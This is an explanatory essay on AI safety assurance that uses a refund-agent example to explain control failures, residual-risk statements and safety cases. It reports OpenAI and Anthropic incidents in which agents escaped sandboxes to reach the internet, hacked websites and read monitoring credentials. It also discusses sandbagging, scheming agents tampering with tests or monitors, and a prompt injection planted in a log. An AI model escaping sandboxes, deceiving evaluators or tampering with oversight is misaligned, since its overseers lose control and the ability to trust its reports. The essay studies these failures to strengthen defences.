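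A boundary failed again on September 20, while OpenAI was training a model meant to work only with a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reports that the model reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

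The queries seem to have done no harm, but the safety case had assumed that they were impossible. OpenAI abandoned that model and stopped all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The monitoring had worked, and without its alert OpenAI might have kept relying on a boundary that no longer held.

Before it resumed training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking models attack its research systems. The company had reduced the number of outside connections after July but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, adds that the agents found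 no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. These results are fairly reassuring about the monitors but less so about the network boundary.

One weakness of red-teaming as evidence is that the testers may miss something. In July 2025, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI at first thought both were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, the same team combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. If the experts had stopped a little earlier, they would have reached the wrong conclusion despite doing competent, sincere work.

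A control can also hold against every attacker who has tried it and then fail against the next model. A red-team result shows that particular attackers did not get through with the time and computing power they had. It supports a claim about an agent only if the agent is no more capable than those attackers. The evidence therefore stops applying when a more capable model arrives, even if the control hasn't changed. A structural control works regardless of what the model decides to do, but a more capable model may still be able to get around it.

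Claims about such controls therefore rest on measurements of the model's ability too, and are subject to all the difficulties of testing. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test would make outdated evidence about its sandbox look current. OpenAI tries to keep its evidence up to date by having its strongest models attack the boundary continuously, and it has made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it requires for frontier training. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This standard is sensible, but a model in training may become more capable than any model that tested its boundary.

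How often an agent tries to get out matters too. If an agent makes an attempt in a fraction t of its runs, and a fraction s of attempts succeed, the rate of breaches is

t × s

If t is 1 in 1,000 and s is 1 in 100, about one run in 100,000 would end in a breach. OpenAI's technical report describes an evaluation, built after the July incident, of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's normal harness with its normal instructions. A hundredfold drop in t would reduce breaches to about one in 10 million runs. But the developer can only estimate t from tests of the model's behaviour, and s can rise abruptly, because once one agent has found a way through, others that learn of it may succeed nearly every time.

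Evidence for the shop's cap should stay valid much longer. A more capable refund agent can still send only an order number and an amount, and its capability doesn't affect the check on whether T + a exceeds 5,000. But it might be better at persuading a clerk to approve a refund above $200, so the shop should test that step again whenever its supplier upgrades the model.

### Controls that fail together

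After the July incident, OpenAI's technical report recommended several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Two imperfect controls can be very strong together, but only if they rarely fail at the same time.

Suppose the shop improves the model that filters refund requests until it misses only 1 wrong request in 100. A clerk then reviews refunds above $200 and also misses 1 in 100. If the clerk is no more likely to miss the requests that fooled the filter than any others, both miss a wrong request with probability

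0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's mistakes have a shared cause, such as a forged receipt that fools both. This is a common-cause failure. If p is the probability that each control fails and β is the share of its failures that come from the shared cause, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both controls fail, and the squared term is the probability that the two fail separately on the same request. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if their failures were independent.

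A third control, equally good and exposed to the same shared cause, would make surprisingly little difference:

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two controls both fail | Three controls all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

The probability that all the controls fail never drops below βp, however many controls of this kind the shop adds. With β at 10%, the shop would gain far more from removing the shared cause than from hiring a second clerk.

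Engineers look for shared causes of failure by listing what each control depends on, including its information, software, settings and staff. Anything listed under two controls could make both fail. At the shop, the filter and the clerk may both rely on the agent's summary of the case. The filter and the agent may run on the same supplier's model, in which case a trick that works on one may work on the other. One engineer's password may be enough to change both the filter and the cap.

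Anthropic's classifier gap had a cause of this type, since a single setting disabled both the blocking and the logs that might have revealed the gap. Sabin reports that the secrets agents read in OpenAI's systems during the July incident included credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might be able to interfere with the monitor as well as the boundary.

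Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, and the value of β is often little more than an educated guess. The shop can check the guess by collecting 100 wrong requests that got past the filter and mixing them into the clerk's normal work. The clerk would miss about one if their errors were independent of the filter's, and about eleven if a tenth of failures were shared. If the clerk misses five or more, the shop should stop assuming independence, because an independent clerk would miss that many less than 1% of the time. A good result is less conclusive, since the 100 requests may not include the forgery that would fool both.

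All these calculations assume that failures are accidental. An attacker who finds a way past the filter can keep using it while trying to get past the clerk. The figure of 1 in 925 is also too optimistic against such an attacker, who has to defeat each control only once. Separate controls still help by slowing attackers down and giving staff more chances to notice them, but multiplying the controls' failure rates does not give the probability that a determined attacker succeeds.

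### Keeping a control in place

The manager might raise the daily cap to $15,000 for the Christmas rush and forget to lower it in January. The promise about $5,000 would then be false, even though the code was still correct and the agent was no more capable.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied how controls can weaken in this way at an AI developer that uses an agent to write its own code. They based this generic developer on public documents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed it already had monitoring, human review, access controls and some sandboxing. They applied three methods that safety engineers use for complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants.

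One method checks a written plan for gaps, such as an action assigned to nobody. Four important tasks had no named owner in the public documents: keeping the access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. The researchers accept that companies may have assigned these tasks internally, but an outsider can't count on a pause if no public document names who may order it.

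Another method looks for commands that are unsafe because of when or how someone gives them. In one scenario, every part of the system works as designed, but the safety team orders a shutdown only after the agent has done the damage, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning arrives late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people got through roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after the company had accepted the agent's code.

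The incidents at OpenAI support the concern about late responses. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the company discovered the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

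The third method looks for ordinary, reasonable adjustments that add up to a hazard. Managers grant exceptions to permissions and don't withdraw them. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent produces more code each month, while the number of reviewers stays the same. These changes come from the same pressures, mainly the wish to work faster and see fewer false alarms, so they tend to weaken several controls at once. Gradual erosion is therefore another shared cause of failure, which a list of passwords and software would not reveal.

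Carlucci and colleagues also describe changes that are more sudden or less visible. When a new model replaces an old one, the monitor stays calibrated to the old model's behaviour until somebody updates it. Reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new work by the standard of its earlier code and tests. They usually read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and even careful reviewers tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

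The researchers derived these possibilities from public descriptions, without observing a company at work. Language models helped them generate some of the scenarios, and other analysts might have produced a different list. Their method for studying erosion also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it could understate the problem if an agent were deliberately evading its controls. Late responses have since happened at OpenAI, but the evidence for gradual erosion will stay limited until developers publish figures over time.

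Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that would help, including the share of activity that the monitor covers, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of the agent's code compared with the reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions. The shop could track some of these on a single page. It could also send the payment service a harmless test request above the cap every morning and raise an alarm if the service accepts it. Someone would then notice a lapse within a day. Any exception, such as the Christmas cap, should have an end date that the software enforces.

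Regular checks take computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the models it monitors. A monitor is also a control, so it can have gaps and faults or fall out of use, and a second monitor added to watch it could fail in the same ways. A better solution is to decide in advance what happens when a control breaks. The Insider reports that if Control Room stops working, all requests to OpenAI's frontier research models fail until it recovers. The shop can apply the same rule by having the payment service refuse every unapproved refund when it cannot read the day's total. A broken database would then delay refunds to honest customers, but it would not remove the cap.

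## Residual risk and how to state it

Even if all four payment limits hold, a false story about a $40 jumper can trick the agent into paying. This is part of the shop's residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. A residual-risk statement records that risk, the conditions it depends on and who accepts it.

Residual risk is easily confused with the risk before controls. Without controls, the agent could use the shop's bank account directly, and one successful fraudster might empty it. If an engineer discovers that the cap never worked, the shop has faced this larger risk all along.

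Residual risk becomes accepted risk when the owners agree to it, but it exists whether or not they do. They might accept a loss of $60,000 a year and reject one of $1,825,000. Rejecting the larger loss doesn't reduce the risk until they lower the cap or take the agent offline.

Residual doubt is a known weakness in the argument or evidence that nobody has removed. Suppose no engineer has checked what the payment service does when ten requests arrive at once. The missing check costs the shop nothing by itself, but it is a reason to distrust the $5,000 limit. If e is the chance that the argument for a control is wrong, then

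expected loss = (1 − e) × loss if the argument is right + e × loss if it is wrong

Suppose the shop's account holds $200,000 and a fraudster controls the agent for a day. The shop loses $5,000 if the cap works and could lose everything if it doesn't. If there is a 5% chance that the cap is flawed, the expected loss could be as high as $4,750 + $10,000 = $14,750. About two thirds of that comes from the possible flaw.

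Unknown hazards are ways of losing money that nobody at the shop has thought of. A statement can't list them, but it can give a limit that applies to them too.

A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is not a residual-risk statement because it doesn't specify the hazard, its size or the conditions. The same disclaimer would fit an agent that loses $60 a year and one that loses $60,000.

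### Lists and numbers

Some statements list the hazards the controls leave uncovered. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designs protections for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The design assumes an attacker already controls the agent, so every limit has to be enforced outside the model. For example, an attacker might plant a line in a log telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. A gateway in front of the agent's tools blocks the request, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, Kubernetes itself blocks it.

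Five risks remain after all seven layers of controls:

- The agent may do something harmful that the rules allow, such as restarting a service at the wrong moment.
- It may write misleading summaries or propose subtly harmful changes for people to approve.
- Sensitive data may leave through the model's supplier, because the agent has to send the model whatever it is working on.
- The isolation software and the program that enforces the rules may have flaws of their own.
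- The many separate rules may drift out of step with one another.

All five risks are present at the shop. The jumper refund breaks no rule, a clerk may rely on a slanted summary, and customers' addresses go to the company that supplies the model. The payment service may have a bug, and the Christmas cap may still be in place in February. The list also helps a company decide where to put its effort. For misleading summaries, Podala Narasimha considers careful human review the real control, so more isolation software would not help.

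But a list doesn't show how large each risk is, so the reader can't tell whether harmful restarts happen every week or once a decade. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements but proposes experiments to obtain them. One disables the layers above each control to see whether that control prevents the harm on its own. Another counts how many approvals staff must give for each incident and measures how long those approvals take.

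Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to give the risk a number. They begin with a path from a fault to a harm. For a warehouse robot, a corrupted sensor reading might spread to its data and planning, delay its reaction and end in a collision. The score for a path is

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, Rᵢ how exposed the path is to it, and E how feasible it is to exploit. S is the severity of the final consequence and A is how far the harm spreads. K measures how well the controls work:

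K = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them

Both chances refer to the same period. Karim and colleagues calculate them from a Markov model, in which the system moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. If the controls halve the chance of catastrophe, K is 2 and the score halves. A control that isn't on the path to catastrophe leaves K unchanged. The full score adds a penalty for time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe, but the penalty is negligible in their two examples, which cover only 0.75 seconds.

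| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with controls | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Residual-risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile of simulated scores | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

Multiplying the chance of catastrophe by K gives the chance without controls, about 77% for the robot and 30% for the banking agent. The controls therefore prevent about a third of the robot's catastrophes and a quarter of the banking agent's. The scores are harder to interpret because they have no unit, such as dollars or injuries. Karim and colleagues recommend using them only for comparison.

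Even the comparison depends mostly on two assigned inputs, severity and spread. Severity is set at 1.8 million for the robot and 0.9 million for the banking agent, and spread at 1.65 and 1.25. These alone would make the robot's score 2.64 times the banking agent's. The actual ratio is 2.65, because the other inputs, including the carefully modelled K, almost cancel out.

Errors in assumed inputs also multiply. If each of the five inputs in the numerator is twice its true value, the score is 32 times its true value. The formula treats those inputs as independent, although attackers may well try an easy attack more often. Karim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave measured inputs to future work. Their method is more convincing for comparing controls within one system, because the assumed severity stays the same. For the robot, weakening detection or response raised the score most,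 which helps an engineer decide what to improve.

A verbal rating, such as "very low", gives the rough size of a risk without requiring a figure for every input. Anthropic uses such ratings for the most serious risks from its models.

### What a usable statement contains

The shop's owners need a statement that helps them decide whether to keep the agent running, lower the cap or buy insurance. Like the manager's safety claim about release 4, it has to name the hazard, the conditions and the period. It also has to give the size of the risk in a definite unit, such as dollars a year.

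A report should state the evidence for its estimate alongside the size of the residual risk. A limit that an engineer has proved deserves more trust than an estimate from 1,000 tests, and readers can't tell which they have from the figure alone. The author should also list the known doubts, since the author is often best placed to know them.

Someone has to accept the risk, and it should be someone who bears the loss or answers for it. The manager who wants to launch the agent is a poor choice. The owners can accept the risk of losing their own money, but they can't simply accept, on a customer's behalf, the risk that the agent will disclose that customer's address. A statement about that risk would also have to meet any legal duties.

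Finally, the statement should name the events that would void it, so that people don't keep relying on it after the facts have changed. Some of these events are changes to the system, such as a new model or a higher cap. Others are observations. Suppose the shop found no wrong payments in its 1,000 tests, then audits 1,000 real cases and finds five. If the error rate were the same in both sets, all five would fall among the real cases only about once in 32 times. The owners should then suspect that the tests don't resemble real use.

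### The refund agent's statement

The shop's statement could look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent pays refunds the shop does not owe, without a person's approval |
| Conditions | Release 4, with its present model, instructions and tools, handles 100,000 written cases over the next twelve months with all four payment limits in force |
| Most the shop can lose | $1,825,000 a year, or $5,000 a day, whatever the model does |
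| Most the tests suggest it will lose | About $60,000 a year (300 payments of $200), if real cases resemble the tests |
| Evidence | Proof and tests of the daily cap; 1,000 test cases without a wrong payment |
| Doubts | The tests include few skilled fraudsters; the model may have recognised them as tests; an old refund script may still reach the bank |
| Not covered | Refunds that a clerk approves, disclosed addresses, refunds the agent wrongly refuses |
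| Accepted by | A named owner, with the date |
| Void if | The supplier changes the model, someone changes a limit or adds a way to pay, or an audit of 1,000 real cases finds five wrong payments |

The two sums differ by a factor of 30 because they rest on different assumptions. The shop could lose at most $1,825,000 if a fraudster controlled the agent every day of the year. The $60,000 is the upper limit on the loss, at 95% confidence, based on the test results and assuming next year's customers behave like the simulated ones. The actual loss could be much lower than either.

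To lose $1,825,000 in payments of $200, the agent would have to make 9,125 wrong payments, or about one in every 11 cases. An agent with that error rate would almost never get through 1,000 test cases without a mistake. The tests are therefore strong evidence against such a loss from ordinary customers, but very weak evidence about a year in which someone discovers wording that works every time and sells it to other fraudsters.

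Owners who saw only the $60,000 might not prepare for such an attack, while those who saw only the $1,825,000 might reject an agent that would probably cost them very little. The owners would also need to improve the two figures in different ways. Lowering the cap to $2,500 would halve the maximum loss but provide no new evidence about the agent's judgement. A clean result on the 500 matched pairs could reduce the $60,000 to about $6,000 but would leave the maximum unchanged.

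The $60,000 figure depends on a structural control as well as on the tests. The tests limit the number of wrong payments to 300, and the approval rule limits each unapproved payment to $200. Without that rule, 300 wrong payments could add up to almost any amount.

The owners can also use the cap to estimate losses from more realistic attacks. If staff would notice an attack within a week, it could cost up to $35,000 on top of the losses from ordinary mistakes. That estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that staff would notice that quickly.

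The manager's promise of at most 100 wrong payments doesn't appear in the statement, because 1,000 clean cases can't support it.

### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models several times, so we can see how a verbal rating holds up as the models and the evidence change.

| Date | Main model assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
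| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not arguing that Anthropic had reached a level fixed in advance. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, endorsed the risk rating but questioned some of the arguments. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot's lead author doubts that anyone can rule out rare failures in which something in the context causes a model to depart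 from its normal behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A statement that gives only the marginal risk can be misleadingly reassuring, because if the whole industry is dangerous, a company can add little to the total and still run a dangerous system.

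Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) estimates separately how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Anthropic considered it its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable than earlier models and better at getting around restrictions. A model can therefore be better behaved than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

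Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in model capabilities. thezvi quotes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but the company raised the rating because it had become less sure of them.

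Greater doubt about the arguments for safety is a good reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the arguments are right and 1 in 100 if they are wrong. If there is a 1% chance that they are wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If there is a 10% chance, it is about 1 in 900, more than five times higher, even if no model has changed.

### The argument behind the August rating

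Anthropic defined the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. It focused on eight pathways to catastrophe, including undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code and escaping the company's control. It set aside deliberately created misalignment after arguing that the risk from it is low.

Anthropic then divided the remaining risk by what it knows about the misalignment and how widely it would appear. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would be expected to reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each kind is

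chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

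The division lets critics say which part of the argument is wrong. thezvi doubts that safeguards would work against unknown pervasive misalignment. If misalignment is widespread and still unknown, Anthropic's means of detecting it have already failed, so the chance of preventing the harm must be lower than usual. Context-dependent misalignment isn't necessarily a milder problem, because the model might be misaligned when it is confident nobody is testing it.

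Much of the argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The company cites evaluations in which models were poor at reasoning without writing out their steps, keeping secrets in their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing carefully when to act. If models can't hide misalignment well, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that they have little of it.

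Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The argument therefore has the same weakness as controls that can all fail from the same cause. A model skilled at concealment could produce good test results, uneventful internal use and monitors that raise no alerts, so these are not three independent reasons for confidence.

The cybersecurity incidents behind the higher rating show that misbehaviour can also go unnoticed without much concealment, so readable transcripts are evidence of good behaviour only if somebody reads them. According to thezvi, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after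 OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The incidents also raise some doubt about the claim itself. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and acted in ways consistent with knowing this. Its written reasoning may therefore not have reflected what it had worked out. But the models were only trying to solve the exercises they had been given, which is far from secretly planning to cause a catastrophe.

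Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that there is currently no strong evidence that alignment tests would reveal unknown misalignment. One way to get better evidence is to plant misaligned behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests detect it. Anthropic has some figures of this kind for its monitoring. The second stage of that monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most true alarms. Such figures can help estimate the third factor in the formula, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

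### Ratings without units

Anthropic's ratings have no agreed numerical meaning, and their wording is inconsistent. In its February report, Anthropic rated three of the four risks "very low" but called all four "low" in the summary. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave the sabotage rating for Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", without the "very". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". In August, it changed a "very low" in the February report to "low".

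Without a definition of "very low", a reader can't tell whether it is above or below a threshold such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million a year. After reading the August report, thezvi would lean towards "medium", but it is hard to know whether thezvi thinks the risk is higher or just uses the terms differently.

Anthropic could reply that nobody has data on how often AI causes a global catastrophe, so a precise figure would be made up. Karim and colleagues' score of 2,563,283 looks exact, but experts assigned its inputs. A rating better reflects how little anyone knows. It can also be informative without a unit, as when Anthropic rated Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models.

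This is a good reason not to give a precise figure, but not to leave the ratings undefined. Anthropic's reports already put a number on the size of the harm, since they focus on actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. Anthropic could also define its ratings, for instance by using "very low" only when its assessors put the chance below 1 in 10,000 a year. The rating would still be a judgement, but outsiders could dispute it and see later whether it had changed. Defined ranges would also bring the Risk Reports closer to Anthropic's (2026) description of them as quantifying risk.

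### Risks that nobody has listed

The August argument also depends on the eight pathways representing the ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe. thezvi objects that a company prepares for the dangers on its own list. Success against those eight is therefore poor evidence about a danger that isn't on the list. For example, cybersecurity incidents raised the August rating even though cybersecurity was not one of the report's main categories of risk.

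No list can fully answer this objection, but a limit on the outcome can answer part of it. The shop's daily cap also limits losses from tricks nobody has invented yet, so the statement should include the maximum loss even if it seems very unlikely. The cap does not protect against an unlisted kind of harm, such as the agent insulting customers until they leave.

Anthropic has no comparable cap on the harm a model could do, so it has to rely more on noticing the unexpected. thezvi recommends that monitors flag anything they don't understand and sample every kind of activity, including steps that seem harmless. As of the August report, Anthropic's monitoring excluded steps in which the model used no tools.

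Operators can also measure how incomplete their lists have been. Suppose the shop finds ten different causes of wrong payments in a year, and four were missing from its statement. The owners should then expect next year's list to miss a substantial share as well, though ten causes are too few to estimate that share precisely.

### Disclosure in place of reduction

A company might publish a careful account of its risks without changing what it does. Anthropic's policy changes give some reason for this worry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says missing the goals would reflect poorly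 on it, but describes the goals as "no hard commitments".

The February report also concluded that Anthropic's continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic made that judgement itself, although most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in the company's decisions. The shop's owners, by contrast, accept a loss of their own money.

Anthropic (2026) says that it changed the policy partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The reports have partly done this by revealing errors that outsiders would have struggled to discover, including the gap in the biological weapons filters. Even thezvi, a severe critic, is grateful for the reports and thinks somewhat better of the company for publishing its mistakes. A promise to keep risk acceptable is also worth little if nobody outside the company can see how it estimates the risk.

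Disclosure reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published much more about its models while its own rating of the risk went up, so more detailed reports are not evidence of lower risk. The models also became far more capable over that period, so the higher rating doesn't show that Anthropic disclosed risks instead of reducing them.

One remedy is to decide in advance what each warning sign will trigger. For one of the eight pathways, Anthropic says it would invest in further safeguards if necessary. thezvi wants Anthropic to specify when that would be and what it would do, and to commit to doing it. The shop can add such a commitment to its statement. If an audit finds five wrong payments, the payment service could automatically send every refund to a clerk until the owners sign a new statement. Customers would wait longer for refunds, which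 would give the owners a reason to deal with the problem quickly.

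## How a safety case joins controls, tests and remaining risk

The shop now has a log of clean tests, four payment limits, some evidence that the limits work and a statement of the risk that remains. The owner would still have to work out how these fit together, and which conclusions to drop if one of them turned out to be wrong. A safety case is that reasoning, written down so that other people can check it.

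Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. In Britain they spread after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and regulations required this from 1992. Operators had previously mainly had to follow the regulator's rules, but now they also had to explain why their own platform was safe.

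*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The refund agent's case relies mainly on control, but it also needs some trust in the agent's judgement because the limits let small wrong refunds through.

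### The parts of a safety case

A safety case needs context as well as claims, evidence and the argument connecting them. The context defines the terms of a claim, including which release of the agent the claim covers and for how long. For the shop, it must also define "day" as a calendar day, because the payment service resets its total at midnight.

A warrant is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. For the 1,000 clean tests, the warrant is that next year's customers resemble the simulated ones. Authors can easily leave out such a warrant because it seems obvious to them.

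A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undo a claim or a step in the argument for it. If the bank statement shows $6,000 of unapproved refunds on one day, the claim about the cap is false. If the grader overlooked wrong payments, the test log is bad evidence. Even an accurate log can fail to support the claim, for instance if the model detected the tests and behaved more carefully than usual. An author who finds a defeater can show that it is false, change the system so it no longer applies, or leave it in the case as a residual doubt.

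### The refund agent's case

The shop starts with the claim it wants to make:

> Over the next twelve months, the wrong refunds that release 4 pays without a person's approval will total at most $5,000 on any calendar day and, if its customers resemble the simulated ones, at most $60,000 over the year.

The shop splits this claim by hazard. A fraudster might gain control of what the agent requests, or the agent might make ordinary mistakes, such as believing the false story about the $40 jumper.

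Against the fraudster, the shop assumes the worst about the model's behaviour and relies only on the limits. The daily maximum holds if every refund goes through the payment service, the service enforces the cap, and nobody changes the cap during the year.

For ordinary mistakes, the shop relies on the test results and the $200 approval rule together, as it did for the $60,000 in the residual-risk statement.

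| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the payment service | A list of the accounts, keys and programs that can move money | An old refund script may still reach the bank |
| The service never exceeds the daily cap | A proof, and tests of what the proof assumes | The bank might carry out one instruction twice |
| No order gets more than $200 without approval | A review of the code, and tests | Two requests might arrive before the service records either |
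| The limits stay in place | A test request above each limit every morning | One engineer's password can change both the limits and the test |
| The agent pays wrongly in at most 300 of 100,000 cases | 1,000 clean tests | Few tests involve skilled fraudsters, and the model may have recognised them as tests |

The shop's owners decide whether such losses are acceptable, since the table can't show this. They accept the losses by signing the residual-risk statement, which is the last part of the case. Without their signature, the shop can't claim that its agent is safe, even though both figures are well supported.

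The structure becomes useful when something goes wrong with the evidence. Here is what happens to each half of the top claim if the shop loses one item:

| Evidence removed | Daily maximum of $5,000 | Yearly estimate of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 clean tests | Stands | Falls |
| The proof of the daily cap | Falls | Stands |
| The review of the $200 rule | Stands | Falls |
| The list of routes to the bank | Falls | Falls |
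| The morning test of the limits | Falls | Falls |

A claim that loses its support may still be true, but the shop no longer has good reason to make it. Both halves depend on the list of routes, because a script that bypasses the payment service avoids both the cap and the $200 rule. An engineer could probably write that list in a day. The manager originally wanted to show the owners the 1,000 tests, which took much more work and support only the yearly estimate.

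### A coding agent for robots

The refund agent can lose only money under this claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a setting where a mistake could injure somebody. RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people, wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The researchers concentrated on scheming, partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on it that a company like RobotCorp might use as part of its own.

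A scheming agent could cause harm through the code it writes, for example by hiding a fault that makes a robot arm move when someone is within reach. The study also identifies attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a path to harm. That infrastructure would include the tests, monitors and records RobotCorp uses to judge whether the code is safe. An agent that could alter them could make dangerous code appear safe, so RobotCorp has to protect its evidence from the agent as carefully as it protects the robots. Similarly, the shop can't rely on its morning test if the refund agent can edit the result.

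The part of the case about overseeing the agent's code began with a warrant from earlier work, but the researchers later withdrew it and revised the defeaters. Reusing a warrant is risky because it may depend on facts about the original setting. A developer might have good evidence that its own monitors would catch a scheming agent, but that evidence is of little use to RobotCorp if RobotCorp uses different monitors or has nobody on call at night.

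The case also includes a claim about taking the agent down once a problem appears, and the researchers raised three challenges to it. First, some time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it. Second, the agent may become more capable during the period the case covers, so a claim made in January might not fit the agent in use in November. Third, some of the agent's code may already be running in products sold to customers. Switching off the agent would not remove that code, so RobotCorp would also need a way to recall or update its robots. The refund agent leaves much less behind, because the losses stop once the shop cuts it off from the payment service.

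Because RobotCorp is fictional, its controls can't be tested, and its safety case can only set out which controls a real company would have to build and what evidence it would have to collect before making the claim. Even so, Barrett and colleagues found that working through the argument changed the system and the decision as well as the document. The shop could expect the same. When its engineer lists the routes to the bank and finds the old script, the sensible response is to disable the script rather than describe it in the safety case.

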